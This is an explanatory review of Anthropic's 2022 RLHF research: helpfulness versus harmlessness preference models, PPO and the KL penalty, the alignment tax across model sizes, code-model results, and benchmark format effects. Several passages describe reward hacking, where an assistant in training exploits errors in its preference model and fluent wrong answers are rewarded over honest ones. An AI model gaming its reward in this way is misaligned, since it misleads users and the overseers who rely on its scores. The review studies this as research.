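Bai and colleagues suggest that a preference model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data may first classify a request as reasonable or harmful, then apply the matching standard. Larger models would be better at making this distinction, so they would need to compromise less between the two standards.

Tanwar and Atanasova looked for signs of competition inside their models. They identified the neurons (individual units in the network) most active on each kind of data and found that the helpfulness-only and harmlessness-only models shared about half of them. Switching off the shared neurons in a mixed model lowered its scores by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests, much more than switching off neurons linked to only one goal.

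They then copied the activity of the shared neurons from each single-goal model into the mixed one. The activity from the two single-goal models tended to push the mixed model in opposite directions on harmlessness tests, but hardly did so on helpfulness tests. A larger network might have more room to keep the two goals apart, but they did not test whether the overlap shrinks with size.

The way Anthropic collected the data probably made the conflict worse. Because the workers picked the more harmful response, the data contained many examples of what to avoid and few of a good reply to a harmful request, such as an explanation of why the request is dangerous. Bai and colleagues recommend asking workers to choose the better response instead. Collecting different data could therefore reduce the conflict at any model size.

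The conflict has persisted in larger models. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for preference models, found that among the strongest, those that ranked high on helpfulness tended to rank lower on harmlessness. Bai and colleagues expected caution to keep reducing performance somewhat.

### Adding summaries

To test whether any second goal would cause the same conflict, Bai and colleagues mixed their helpfulness and harmlessness data with the summary comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues, rewritten as conversations in which a person asks for a summary of an article. Large preference models trained on the mixture were as accurate on both kinds of data as models trained on each kind separately.

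Training a preference model on two tasks at once therefore doesn't have to reduce its accuracy. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict because they can rank the same two responses in opposite orders, while a preference for good summaries rarely contradicts either. The request for a summary also makes the task easy to recognize, so mixing in summarization was a fairly easy test.

### Why this is not an alignment tax

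The 13M model's 7.4-point loss is the difference in accuracy on response pairs between two preference models with different training weights, not between an assistant and its base model. An assistant could lose accuracy on exam questions even if its preference model handled both goals perfectly.

Askell and colleagues expect that a model that can't recognize good responses will probably have trouble learning to produce them. But a preference model with high accuracy can still make errors that matter in RLHF. Anthropic's preference model scored 86% on the roughly 200 alignment items from 2021, on which people averaged 75%. It still strongly preferred a fluent but wrong explanation of American presidential elections to a response that admitted ignorance and suggested Google. The wrong explanation gave the total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win.

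Training an assistant to maximize a preference model's score can reward responses that the model wrongly rates highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes an experiment in which one fixed preference model stood in for the human judges and a second was trained on its choices. Optimizing responses too far for the second model's score could lower their score from the first.

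## RLHF training and benchmark accuracy from 13M to 52B parameters

Bai and colleagues trained models of all seven sizes with RLHF, using a preference model's score as the reward, and compared them with the base models on the benchmarks.

### One training run

Each run began with a context-distilled model and required many prompts, meaning conversations that stop just before the assistant's turn. Anthropic made 137,000 by deleting the responses from its preference data. It generated another 369,000 by showing a large language model about ten good questions from people. The models learned about equally fast from both kinds of prompt, so Anthropic combined them for variety.

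The run then repeated four steps:

1. The model reads a prompt and writes one response of at most 128 tokens.
2. The preference model reads the conversation and the response, and returns a score.
3. The software subtracts a small penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point.
4. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

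During RLHF, the model learns only from text it wrote itself, with no correct answer to copy, so training mostly strengthens behavior it already shows some of the time.

PPO keeps each adjustment small. Suppose responses to a certain prompt usually score 0.6, and the model writes one that scores 1.0. That response did 0.4 better than expected, and this surplus is its advantage, A. Let ρ be the probability of the response under the updated model, divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. PPO then maximizes

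min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A )

where "clip" replaces any ρ below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ρ above 1.2 with 1.2. In the example, raising ρ from 1 to 1.2 increases the result from 0.40 to 0.48, but raising it further to 2 still gives 0.48. The model therefore gains nothing from making one lucky response more than 20% more likely in a single round. When a response scores worse than expected, the formula likewise stops rewarding the model for reducing its probability by more than 20%.

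In the comparison across model sizes, Anthropic trained on each response only once. Other experiments in the paper reused each response two or four times, which usually made training more stable. The learning rate was 1% of the pretraining rate.

A training prompt could contain several turns of conversation, but other models had written the assistant's earlier turns, and the model in training wrote only the last one. When paid workers later held full conversations with Anthropic's final assistants, the workers' ratings rose less than the preference model had predicted. The difference between training prompts and live conversations explained a significant part of the shortfall.

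### The reward and its penalty

The full reward for a response was

r_total = r_PM − 0.001 × D_KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r_PM is the preference model's score, π is the model in training and π₀ is the context-distilled model it started from. The KL divergence, which was the loss in context distillation, now measures how far training has moved the model from π₀. Anthropic estimated it from the model's own responses. If the model gives its response a log-probability of −40 and the starting model gives the same text −60, that response adds 20 to the estimate and lowers the reward by 0.02.

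Without a penalty, an assistant might drift toward odd text that the preference model happens to overrate. But Bai and colleagues think the penalty made very little difference for most of training and may have been unnecessary. The divergence typically stayed below 100, which kept the penalty below 0.1. A difference of 0.1 in preference score means that a person would choose the higher-scoring response about 52.5% of the time.

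*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a later paper, tested a KL penalty in an experiment where one fixed preference model stood in for human judges. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the assistant's score from the preference model it trained on, but did not measurably raise its score from the stand-in judge.

Bai and colleagues also admit that there is no good reason to use the raw preference score as the reward. They used it because earlier researchers had, and they suspect that a reward that penalized bad responses more heavily would work better.

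### How far training moved the models

For much of each run, the average reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Bai and colleagues explain this by considering a small shift δ in the model's probabilities. The average reward changes in proportion to δ because nobody had optimized the starting model for this reward, so some small shifts raise it and others lower it. The divergence is zero at the starting model and positive everywhere else, so it has no term proportional to δ and grows with δ². The reward gain is therefore proportional to the square root of the divergence.

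In a made-up example, a model has two possible responses, each with a probability of 50%. The good one earns a reward of 1 and the bad one earns 0. For small shifts in these probabilities, the argument predicts a reward gain of √(KL/2).

| New probability of the good response | Reward gain | KL divergence | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 0.082 | 0.203 |
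| 90% | 0.40 | 0.368 | 0.429 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.589 |

Doubling the gain from 0.1 to 0.2 requires about four times the divergence. The prediction fails only when the model has almost stopped giving the bad response.

Bai and colleagues conclude that most of RLHF training involves only small changes. They suggest that such training may focus the model on a subset of what it could already do rather than teach it new skills, though they call this distinction subtle and perhaps ill-defined.

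The evidence for this is suggestive at best. In the made-up case, the prediction is only 7% too high even after the good response's probability has risen from 50% to 90%, so a roughly straight line on a graph can't rule out shifts that large. The divergence also adds up over a whole response. A divergence of 10 means that a typical response has become about 22,000 times more probable than it was under the starting model. Spread over 128 tokens, that is only 0.08 per token, about the same as the shift from 50% to 70% in the table. The model's choice of each token can therefore change modestly while its responses as a whole change a great deal. The divergence is also measured from the context-distilled model, so it leaves out any changes distillation had already made to the base model.

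When Anthropic trained and scored models of all sizes with the same preference models, large models started with higher scores. But a given increase in the square root of the divergence from the initial model raised reward by about the same amount at every size. A small model therefore had to move about as far as a large one for the same improvement, yet only the small models lost benchmark accuracy.

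### Is the square root a limit?

Bai and colleagues also guessed that the straight line might be an upper bound on the reward that RLHF can reach at a given divergence. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved a version of this:

reward gain ≤ √(2σ² × KL)

The bound holds if extreme rewards under the starting model are no more common than in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If very high rewards are more common, a model can exceed the bound.

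Two years later, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derived an exact formula for the best possible gain. It is λ times the Jeffreys divergence, which is the KL divergence from π to π₀ plus the KL divergence from π₀ to π. Here λ is the strength of the penalty, set at 0.001 in Anthropic's formula. Their proof needs no assumption about how common extreme rewards are. They say their result disproves the square-root rule, but the two rules differ only when training changes the model a lot. For small changes, the two KL divergences are almost equal and the exact formula reduces to the square root. In the first row of the table above, the optimal λ is 2.47 and the Jeffreys divergence is 0.0405, so the gain is 0.10.

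Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compared training methods against this limit on two tasks, safety and summarization. PPO fell well short of it. A much simpler method, which generates N responses and keeps the one that the preference model scores highest, came close. Bai and colleagues had also used this method, which they called rejection sampling, and they estimate very roughly that their final RLHF assistants did about as well as the best of 64 responses, or better. By Mroueh's formula, ln N − (N − 1)/N, the divergence from choosing the best of 64 is at most 3.2. If Anthropic's PPO runs fell short of the limit in the same way as the later ones, they moved the models further than the gain in reward required.

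A higher reward doesn't always mean a better assistant. Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained a separate preference model on each half, and used only one of the two for RLHF. Both gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for RLHF gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the assistant had begun to exploit that model's errors. This test misses errors that both preference models share, which they may have because they learned from the same pool of workers. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the judge's reward in the experiment with a stand-in judge rose with the square root of the divergence before declining.

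### Accuracy on the seven benchmarks

With no solved examples in the input, RLHF lowered the small models' mean accuracy on the seven benchmarks and raised that of the 13B and 52B models. Bai and colleagues call the small models' losses severe. The large models' gains were modest but fairly consistent, with TriviaQA the only exception. Bai and colleagues do not explain this exception, but a better grasp of the instructions probably helps less on TriviaQA than on the multiple-choice tests.

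Ouyang and colleagues mixed pretraining into InstructGPT's RLHF to limit its losses on public benchmarks. Anthropic's large models kept their accuracy without this step.

Bai and colleagues expected that smaller models might struggle to learn from the preference data because it came mostly from 52B models. But paid workers judged that RLHF made even models less than a fiftieth of that size better assistants, although their benchmark accuracy fell.

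When the input included solved examples, the 13B and 52B RLHF models scored about the same as their base versions. Anthropic took the examples from each benchmark's validation set, a portion set aside for tuning, and switched Lambada to its fill-in-the-blank format for these tests. Any difference between the zero-shot and few-shot Lambada results therefore combines the effects of the examples and the format. Listing the answer options in multiple-choice questions tended to help large models and hurt small ones.

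RLHF probably raised the large models' zero-shot accuracy by making them more likely to follow a question with an answer, as a few examples do for a base model. If the gain had come from new knowledge, the large RLHF models should have stayed ahead of the base models when both saw examples.

RLHF raised accuracy less than solved examples in the prompt did. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a base model scores 40% without examples and 60% with them, and that its RLHF version scores 48% without examples. RLHF adds 8 points and the examples add 20, so RLHF closes 40% of the gap. Bai and colleagues argue that a truly helpful model would close all of it, because someone who follows instructions well shouldn't need to see solved examples first. They say their models are very far from that.

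The only figure they give is for TruthfulQA, which isn't one of the seven benchmarks and tests whether a model truthfully answers questions that invite common misconceptions. RLHF improved large models' zero-shot scores on TruthfulQA, and the improvement grew with model size, but RLHF closed a bit less than half of the gap between the zero-shot scores and the scores with 50 examples.

The abstract of the 2022 paper reports improvement on "almost all NLP evaluations" (NLP is natural language processing) and does not mention model size. Only the two largest models improved on most of the tests. The introduction is more careful and specifies large language models when it gives an "almost-categorical no" to the question of whether alignment training compromises capabilities.

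Bai and colleagues write that RLHF training lowers the benchmark accuracy of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, a loss known as the alignment tax. Five of the seven model sizes are below that threshold. The 10 billion figure is a rough reading of the graph, and a crossover at 4 billion fits the data about as well. The figure is also based on average accuracy over seven tests after one training recipe, so a different mix of tests could change it.

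Bai and colleagues also found a decline that the benchmarks did not measure. After RLHF, models already trained on Python were better at telling popular answers from unpopular ones on Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, but worse at predicting the text of those answers, most likely because RLHF does not train models to predict text.

### Why large models might escape the tax

Bai and colleagues don't find the pattern very surprising. They regard aligned behavior as another capability, and earlier research had found that larger models are more capable, need fewer examples to learn a new task, and forget less of what they knew. On this view, a large model can learn to be an assistant without losing its other skills. They didn't test this explanation. They didn't measure what the small models forgot or run an experiment that changed forgetting while keeping size fixed.

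The main evidence for the claim about forgetting is earlier work by Ramasesh and colleagues. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) reports that in this work larger pretrained models forgot less, possibly because their internal representations overlap less. New training would then disturb less of what the model already knew.

*A Deafening Silence* (2026) gives a different reason for the same trend. In the Pythia family of open models, forgetting fell from as much as 3.1 nats (a unit of prediction error) in a 160M model to 0.1 in a 12B model, but the 12B model had also received far fewer new training tokens per parameter. Giving large models more tokens brought the forgetting back, so the study describes forgetting at scale as deferred rather than absent.

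Anthropic's smaller models probably also trained on more tokens per parameter than its larger ones. One pass over all 506,000 prompts, with every response at the 128-token limit, would produce about 65 million response tokens. That is five tokens per parameter for the 13M model but only one per 800 parameters for the 52B model. Context distillation had already added another 350 million tokens, or 27 per parameter for the 13M model and one per 150 parameters for the 52B model. If the Pythia result carries over to RLHF, the crossover size depends on the length of training, and a much longer run could have reduced the 52B model's accuracy too. Anthropic's runs also differed in length and stability across model sizes, which makes the comparison harder still.

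*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) also provides evidence that a model well under 10 billion parameters can go through reinforcement learning with little loss of benchmark accuracy. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 3B assistant model on math, science questions or the use of software tools, and its scores on other benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, stayed nearly unchanged. Supervised finetuning, which trains a model to copy given answers, reached similar performance on the new task but substantially lowered scores on the other benchmarks.

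In their experiments, the KL divergence between the trained and original models on the new task predicted how much a model forgot. A simple curve explained 71% of the variation for language models and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment. But their reward only checked whether the answer was right, while Anthropic's came from a preference model trained on human opinion. Their 3B model had also already gone through assistant training, so its starting score included any tax from that training. The result shows that small models don't always lose accuracy in reinforcement learning, but it can't show whether Anthropic's 2.7B model lost accuracy through forgetting.

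Average accuracy isn't a good measure of forgetting, because a model that starts missing ten questions it used to get right and learns to answer ten others keeps the same score. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared models question by question and corrected for lucky guesses. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, instruction tuning, which teaches a base model to follow requests, caused low to moderate forgetting, and larger models forgot less.

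The same tuning also brought gains, especially in math. Harmon and colleagues think the model probably made better use of knowledge it already had, which is also the most natural explanation of Anthropic's zero-shot bonus. Their paper is inconsistent about whether the gains grow with model size. They also cite an earlier study by Luo and colleagues in which forgetting got worse as models grew, so the trend that Bai and colleagues rely on isn't settled.

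### How others took up the result

Bai and colleagues suggest that researchers may have needed models near the state of the art to draw the right conclusion about RLHF. They warn against extrapolating from small models, and the same caution applies to extrapolating to much larger ones, since a gain in benchmark accuracy at 13B and 52B doesn't guarantee one at those sizes.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, limits the result to "the families studied". His version of the tax, like Δ, can be positive or negative. This complicates fitting a power law to the tax, because the fit uses logarithms and negative numbers have no real logarithm.

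He would also measure the tax at a fixed level of safety, by training every model to the same target before measuring the lost capability. Anthropic instead gave each size the same kind of training, and the resulting models differed in helpfulness and harmlessness. A small model might have needed more training, and lost more capability, to behave as well as the 52B model.

In 2024 several alignment researchers used the result to argue that the idea of an alignment tax might be misleading. They proposed that a method could have a negative tax, making a system more capable because it is aligned, and that this would be better than having no tax, the usual best case. Companies competing to build the strongest systems would then adopt the method out of self-interest. Their main early example was RLHF, with Anthropic's paper as evidence. They pointed out that the leading companies all used it,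 probably because an assistant without it couldn't compete. They conceded that RLHF is imperfect and probably won't work for much more advanced systems, and that nobody knows how far the trend with model size extends.

Critics answered that the negative sign depends on the baseline, because almost any training that makes a base model answer questions will look like a gain. One critic said that under a real tax, the base model would usually perform poorly but occasionally, with exactly the right prompt, show great competence that the assistant version lacks. Anthropic's few-shot tests come close to checking this, and they show no such tax for the large assistants on the seven benchmarks.

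Other critics objected to treating better benchmark scores as progress on alignment. RLHF teaches a model to avoid responses that people recognize as bad, and one commenter argued that this hides failures without removing them. Another argued that alignment work can make a system more useful even if a safe advanced AI is still harder to build than a dangerous one.

The most direct challenge is to the choice of baseline. If a company would otherwise train its model only to be helpful, the alignment tax is the gap between that model and one also trained to be harmless. Bai and colleagues found some evidence of such a gap. Paid workers judging only helpfulness preferred assistants trained only for helpfulness to assistants trained for both goals. But Anthropic's main benchmark graph compares models trained for both goals with base models, so it can't show how much harmlessness training reduced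 accuracy, if at all.

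## RLHF on models trained for programming

Anthropic also ran RLHF on its Python-trained models to see whether assistant training would damage a specialized skill. The human feedback contained almost no code. The workers weren't asked to test the models' programming, and Bai and colleagues think most of them knew little about programming. Any change in programming ability therefore had to come from transfer, in which training on one kind of task changes performance on another.

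A little code may still have reached the preference models through their pretraining on Stack Exchange, which includes sites about programming.

### HumanEval at six sizes

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced HumanEval in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to test Codex, a series of OpenAI models finetuned on public Python code from GitHub. HumanEval has 164 problems, with an average of 7.7 automatic tests each. The team wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many published problems.

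The problems vary a lot in difficulty. In a single attempt, the 12B Codex model had a 90% chance of correctly adding 1 to every number in a list, a 17% chance of correctly summing the odd numbers in even positions, and a 0.5% chance of unscrambling a string whose letters had been rotated in groups of three.

The main measure is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt passes all the tests, averaged over the problems. RLHF generally lowered pass@1 in Anthropic's smaller code models and raised it in the larger ones, as on the other benchmarks. Anthropic could not get RLHF to run stably on the 2.7B code model and left it out, so the size at which RLHF starts to help on code could lie anywhere between 810 million and 13 billion parameters.

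Anthropic shows its results only as curves. Codex was also trained on 100 billion tokens of Python, so its scores give a rough idea of where Anthropic's fall. The last column shows how many problems each model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

| Codex model | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 12M | 2.0% | 8.6% |
| 42M | 5.1% | 15.6% |
| 300M | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| 679M | 16.2% | 41.0% |
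| 2.5B | 21.4% | 59.5% |
| 12B | 28.8% | 72.3% |

A score of 2% is about three problems out of 164. If Anthropic's smallest model started near that level, RLHF could lower its score by only a couple of percentage points, even if the model lost nearly all its ability.

Further training doesn't necessarily make small models worse at programming. When Chen and colleagues finetuned Codex on correct, self-contained functions, pass@1 rose by 6.5 points on average, with consistent gains across model sizes. Their training data closely matched the test, whereas Anthropic's consisted of conversations about other things. This mismatch may explain part of the small models' drop in performance, since a small model may have less capacity to learn a new style of response without getting worse at Python.

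### Several attempts and the choice of temperature

Pass@k generalizes pass@1. The model makes k attempts at a problem, and the problem counts as solved if at least one of them passes. Running exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate, so Chen and colleagues generated 200 per problem and calculated the result for smaller numbers. If c of n attempts pass, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

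where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n all fail. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The more obvious formula, 1 − 0.8³, gives 49%, and on average it comes out too low.

Comparing an RLHF model with its base model on this measure is difficult because RLHF usually lowers a model's entropy, making its choices less varied. Lowering the temperature has a similar effect. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If a base model gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 69% and 31%. If RLHF made only this same change, the RLHF model might score higher at a temperature of 1, but lowering the base model's temperature would give the same gain.

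The best temperature also depends on k, the number of attempts per problem. A single attempt should be the model's best guess, but variety helps when there are 100. For the 679M Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A comparison at one fixed temperature could therefore favor the RLHF model at small k and the base model at large k.

Bai and colleagues checked for this at 52B. They tested the base code model and its RLHF version at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, each with top-p values of 0.95 and 1, for seven values of k from 1 to 100. When they compared each model's best result across the ten sampling settings, the RLHF model scored higher at every k.

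A poor choice of temperature is therefore unlikely to have produced the 52B gain. But the search was coarse, skipping 0.2 and stopping at 1.0, the temperature Chen and colleagues used for pass@100 with their finetuned Codex models. If RLHF narrowed the range of the 52B model's outputs further, its best temperature at large k might be above 1.0, and the search would understate its lead. Choosing the best temperature on the test problems also inflates both models' scores a little, probably by similar amounts.

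The search covered only the 52B models, so temperature could still explain part of the gain at 13B or part of the loss in small models.

### Buggy code in the prompt

A helpful assistant should write correct code even when the code in its prompt contains mistakes, but a base model only continues text, so it may be less likely to do this. Chen and colleagues tested Codex by putting three solved problems before each HumanEval problem, with solutions that were either all correct or all subtly wrong. One of the wrong solutions was a function meant to list the planets between two given planets, but it returned nothing if the first planet was farther from the Sun than the second.

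Codex wrote worse code after the faulty solutions than after the correct ones, and the gap grew with model size, although larger models still wrote more correct code overall. Adding a comment that told the model to write correct code helped only a little. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) attributes the trend to unwanted imitation. In the training data, buggy code is probably followed by more buggy code, so a model that predicts text better will also reproduce bugs more faithfully.

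The effect can be much stronger when the mistake is in the function that the model has to finish. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested four models of 350 million to 6 billion parameters on a version of HumanEval with partly written functions. Their pass@1 was 41–55% when the unfinished code was sound, 0.5–3.1% when it contained a potential bug, and 3.9–9.3% when they were given no unfinished code.

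Bai and colleagues briefly tested their own models on buggy prompts and found that RLHF gave no advantage over the base code models, even after a search over temperature and top-p. This counts against the idea that RLHF had taught the models to aim for correct code. The models had little opportunity to learn this, since the human feedback almost never rewarded a working function over a broken one.

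Another possible explanation is that the buggy code in the prompt removed the difference by showing the models what kind of text should come next, as solved examples do. On the seven other benchmarks, the large RLHF models lost their lead once the input contained solved examples. Testing the same models with correct code in the prompt would help to separate the two explanations.

### Predicting Stack Overflow answers

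Bai and colleagues based their Stack Overflow results on the average log-probability that each code model assigned to an answer. RLHF lowered this average for both popular and unpopular answers, but more for the unpopular ones. To use invented numbers, a base model might average −1.50 per token on a popular answer and −1.55 on an unpopular one, while the RLHF model averages −1.80 and −1.95. The RLHF model is worse at predicting both answers, but the gap between them grows from 0.05 to 0.15.

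The wider gap is weak evidence of better judgment about code. The preference models had already learned from Stack Exchange upvotes, so RLHF may only have taught the language models to prefer the kind of answer that gets upvotes there. Lower entropy could also widen the gap by itself. For example, halving the temperature doubles the difference in log-probability between any two candidate tokens without teaching the model anything new about either.

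Worse text prediction is a drawback for uses such as estimating how likely a piece of text is, but it matters less to someone who asks for a function and runs it. Bai and colleagues mention no model size at which RLHF improved prediction, whereas on HumanEval it lowered the scores of smaller models and raised those of larger ones.

### The prompt did slightly better than RLHF

The HHH prompt had already improved the large code models in the 2021 experiments. When Bai and colleagues gave the base code models this prompt, it raised HumanEval scores slightly more than RLHF did at many values of k.

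The prompt had an advantage on this test because it includes coding examples and an assurance that the code works. The comparison also leaves out an RLHF model given the same prompt, which would have shown whether the gains from prompting and RLHF add up.

The prompt result also affects how to read the RLHF model's lead at every k. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to distinguish new abilities from more reliable use of existing ones. If a base model solves a problem at least once in a few hundred attempts, it already had the ability, and training has only made success more frequent. The models they studied, trained with automatically checked rewards mostly on math and code, beat their base models when k was small, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one math benchmark,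 a 32B base model was about 9% ahead at k = 128. Raising the trained model's temperature to match the base model's entropy did not close the gap.

Anthropic's RLHF model meets that standard, since it was still ahead at k = 100, but this does not necessarily mean it gained new skill. The prompt also raised scores at many values of k, and it can only bring out abilities the model already has, because it changes no parameters. The prompt probably helps because a base model given only a function description continues it as a Python file of unknown quality. That handicap affects all 100 attempts, and either a prompt or RLHF can reduce it. The Codex experiment is consistent with this explanation, since even without buggy examples in its prompt, Codex wrote significantly worse code than it was capable of.

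*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes whether reinforcement learning can add new skill in general as still debated. In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), a 7B model trained with reinforcement learning stayed about 10% ahead of its starting version on a set of recent programming problems, whether the models had one attempt or up to 1,024. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model improved both pass@1 and pass@32 on math problems, but after supervised finetuning it only sharpened what the model could already do.

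*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile such results. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning added real ability only when pretraining had not covered the task heavily and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Anthropic's code models met neither condition, because they had already trained heavily on Python and their RLHF prompts contained almost no programming problems.

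Chen and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if a prompt, or finetuning on far less data than pretraining used, can bring the ability out. By that definition, the 52B base code model could already write the better code, and RLHF made it do so more often without a special prompt. The code results therefore support a modest gain at 13B and 52B, mainly from better elicitation, with little sign that RLHF taught the models to program.

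## How the test format shapes the curve

Four of the seven benchmarks used for Anthropic's main graph are multiple-choice exams with lettered answers. A model can miss one of these questions because it lacks the relevant knowledge, or because it has the knowledge but fails to pick the matching letter. Assistant training can change both abilities, so the measured alignment tax depends partly on the question format.

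### One question in two formats

*Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) shows an OpenBookQA question in the two usual formats. The question is "Poison causes harm to which of the following?", and the options are a tree, a robot, a house and a car.

| Format | What the model reads | What the test compares |
|---|---|---|
| Lettered choices | The question, the four options labeled A to D, and the word "Answer:" | The probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token |
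| Continuation | The question alone | The probabilities of "a tree", "a robot", "a house" and "a car" as the text that follows |

In the lettered format, the most probable of the four letters counts as the model's answer, even if the model gave a higher probability to starting with some other word. In the continuation format, the model processes the question once for each option and never sees the options together. This question then becomes slightly odd, because "the following" no longer refers to anything, and an option such as "none of the above" makes no sense.

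Continuations also need a correction, because long answers have low probabilities and common phrases have high ones whatever the question is. One correction divides the logarithm of the answer's probability by its length. Another divides the answer's probability after the question by its probability without the question. In an invented example, "a car" has a probability of 0.4% after the question and 0.1% without it, while "a tree" has 0.2% and 0.01%. The car has the higher raw probability, but the question made it only 4 times more likely and the tree 20 times more likely, so the tree scores higher under the second correction.

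Bai and colleagues listed lettered choices for MMLU, both ARC sets and OpenBookQA, and compared plain continuations for HellaSwag. The model had to produce only the letter in OpenBookQA, but both the letter and the answer, such as "(B) 8", in MMLU and ARC. A large model can copy the answer from the question once it has picked the letter, but a small one that copies unreliably might do worse on long options.

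Later evidence suggests that these were sensible choices for capable models. Across the 22 models that Lee and colleagues tested without solved examples, the letter format scored 77.8% on ARC's Challenge set and the continuation format scored 41.5%. The letter format also scored more than 20 points higher on MMLU and OpenBookQA. On HellaSwag, the continuation format scored higher, 70.8% to 34.4%.

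### Why letters can produce a sudden jump

Bai and colleagues noticed that accuracy on some tests rose abruptly with model size, and they attributed this to the lettered format, which helped large models and hurt small ones. The curves therefore gave the "arguably misleading" impression that the models had suddenly grasped the subject.

Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, call the missing skill "symbol binding", the ability to connect an option with its letter. GPT-3 chose A when they asked it a question whose options were pizza, a lollipop and French beans, in that order, and it still chose A after they moved French beans to the top.

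Their measure of this skill puts the options in every possible order and counts how often the model picks its most frequent answer. Four options have 24 orders. A model that picks the same answer in 18 of them scores 75%, even if that answer is wrong. A model that always says A scores 25%, since each option comes first in 6 of the 24. On 100 OpenBookQA questions, GPT-2 and the smaller of two InstructGPT models scored close to 25%. The larger InstructGPT model scored far higher, and GPT-3 scored about half as high as the larger InstructGPT model.

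Knowledge and symbol binding seem to be partly separate inside a model as well. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) suggests that a model first selects an option and attaches its letter later, just before answering. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) comes close to testing the second step alone with a question that states that corn is yellow and then asks what color corn is. A model that gets this wrong has a problem with the format, since the question supplies the fact.

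*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, compared the two formats on 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt included five solved examples. On ARC's Challenge set, the eight weakest models scored near chance with letters but above chance with continuations. Llama3-70B scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with continuations.

Parameter count alone didn't determine which format gave a model its higher score. Mistral-7B scored 78.6% with letters, while the first OLMo-7B model did best with continuations, at 46.4%. Gu and colleagues also tested a later OLMo-7B model repeatedly during its training. Its MMLU score with letters stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, then overtook its score with continuations. Anthropic had trained all seven of its models on 400 billion tokens. The models and training data differ, but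 some of Anthropic's smaller models may well have finished training before they learned to answer with letters.

Even the choice of answer labels can create a jump in accuracy between model sizes. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) describes a stricter test, in which a response counts as correct only if it exactly matches the right label. Among instruction-tuned Qwen models, accuracy with the labels A to D rose from 13.1% at 3 billion parameters to 70.4% at 7 billion. With the labels 1 to 4, it rose only from 62.7% to 70.8%. Judged by the A to D results alone, the 7B model would seem to know far more than the 3B one.

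A small model may also learn the format in one training run and fail to learn it in another. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes resetting the last layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B and retraining it 80 times on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU, some runs scored near 0% because the model didn't give valid answers, while others reached 25% or more. The 1.5B model consistently reached about 25% or better. A size sweep with one run per size could therefore show a jump that depends partly on luck.

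### What the format does to the measured tax

A simple model shows how this affects Δ, the assistant's accuracy minus the base model's. Let K be the share of questions to which a model knows the answer, and F the share of those for which it can also produce the right letter. On all other questions it guesses among four options. Its accuracy is then

25% + 75% × K × F

The numbers in this table are invented.

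| Effect of assistant training | K | F | Accuracy | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model loses half its knowledge | 0.40 → 0.20 | 0.10 → 0.10 | 28.0% → 26.5% | −1.5 |
| Medium model gets worse at the format | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.30 → 0.10 | 36.3% → 28.8% | −7.5 |
| Large model gets better at the format | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.70 → 0.90 | 56.5% → 65.5% | +9.0 |
| Large model gets better at the format but loses knowledge | 0.60 → 0.55 | 0.70 → 0.90 | 56.5% → 62.1% | +5.6 |

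The small model is the most damaged but shows the smallest tax. If F were 1, its accuracy would have fallen from 55% to 40%, ten times the measured drop. The medium model shows a large tax even though it lost no knowledge. Both large models show a bonus, although neither gained any knowledge and one lost some.

Language models can also score higher than this model allows, because the options may contain clues. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) cites studies in which models scored well above chance when they were given the options without the question.

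Averaging over seven benchmarks mixes these effects. If a small model is stuck at chance on the four lettered tests and loses 14 points on each of the other three, its mean falls by only 6 points. The severe losses that Bai and colleagues report for small models could therefore understate the damage. But if a middle-sized model had just begun to learn the format, RLHF could have disrupted that skill and made its alignment tax look larger. The format could shift the crossover size in either direction.

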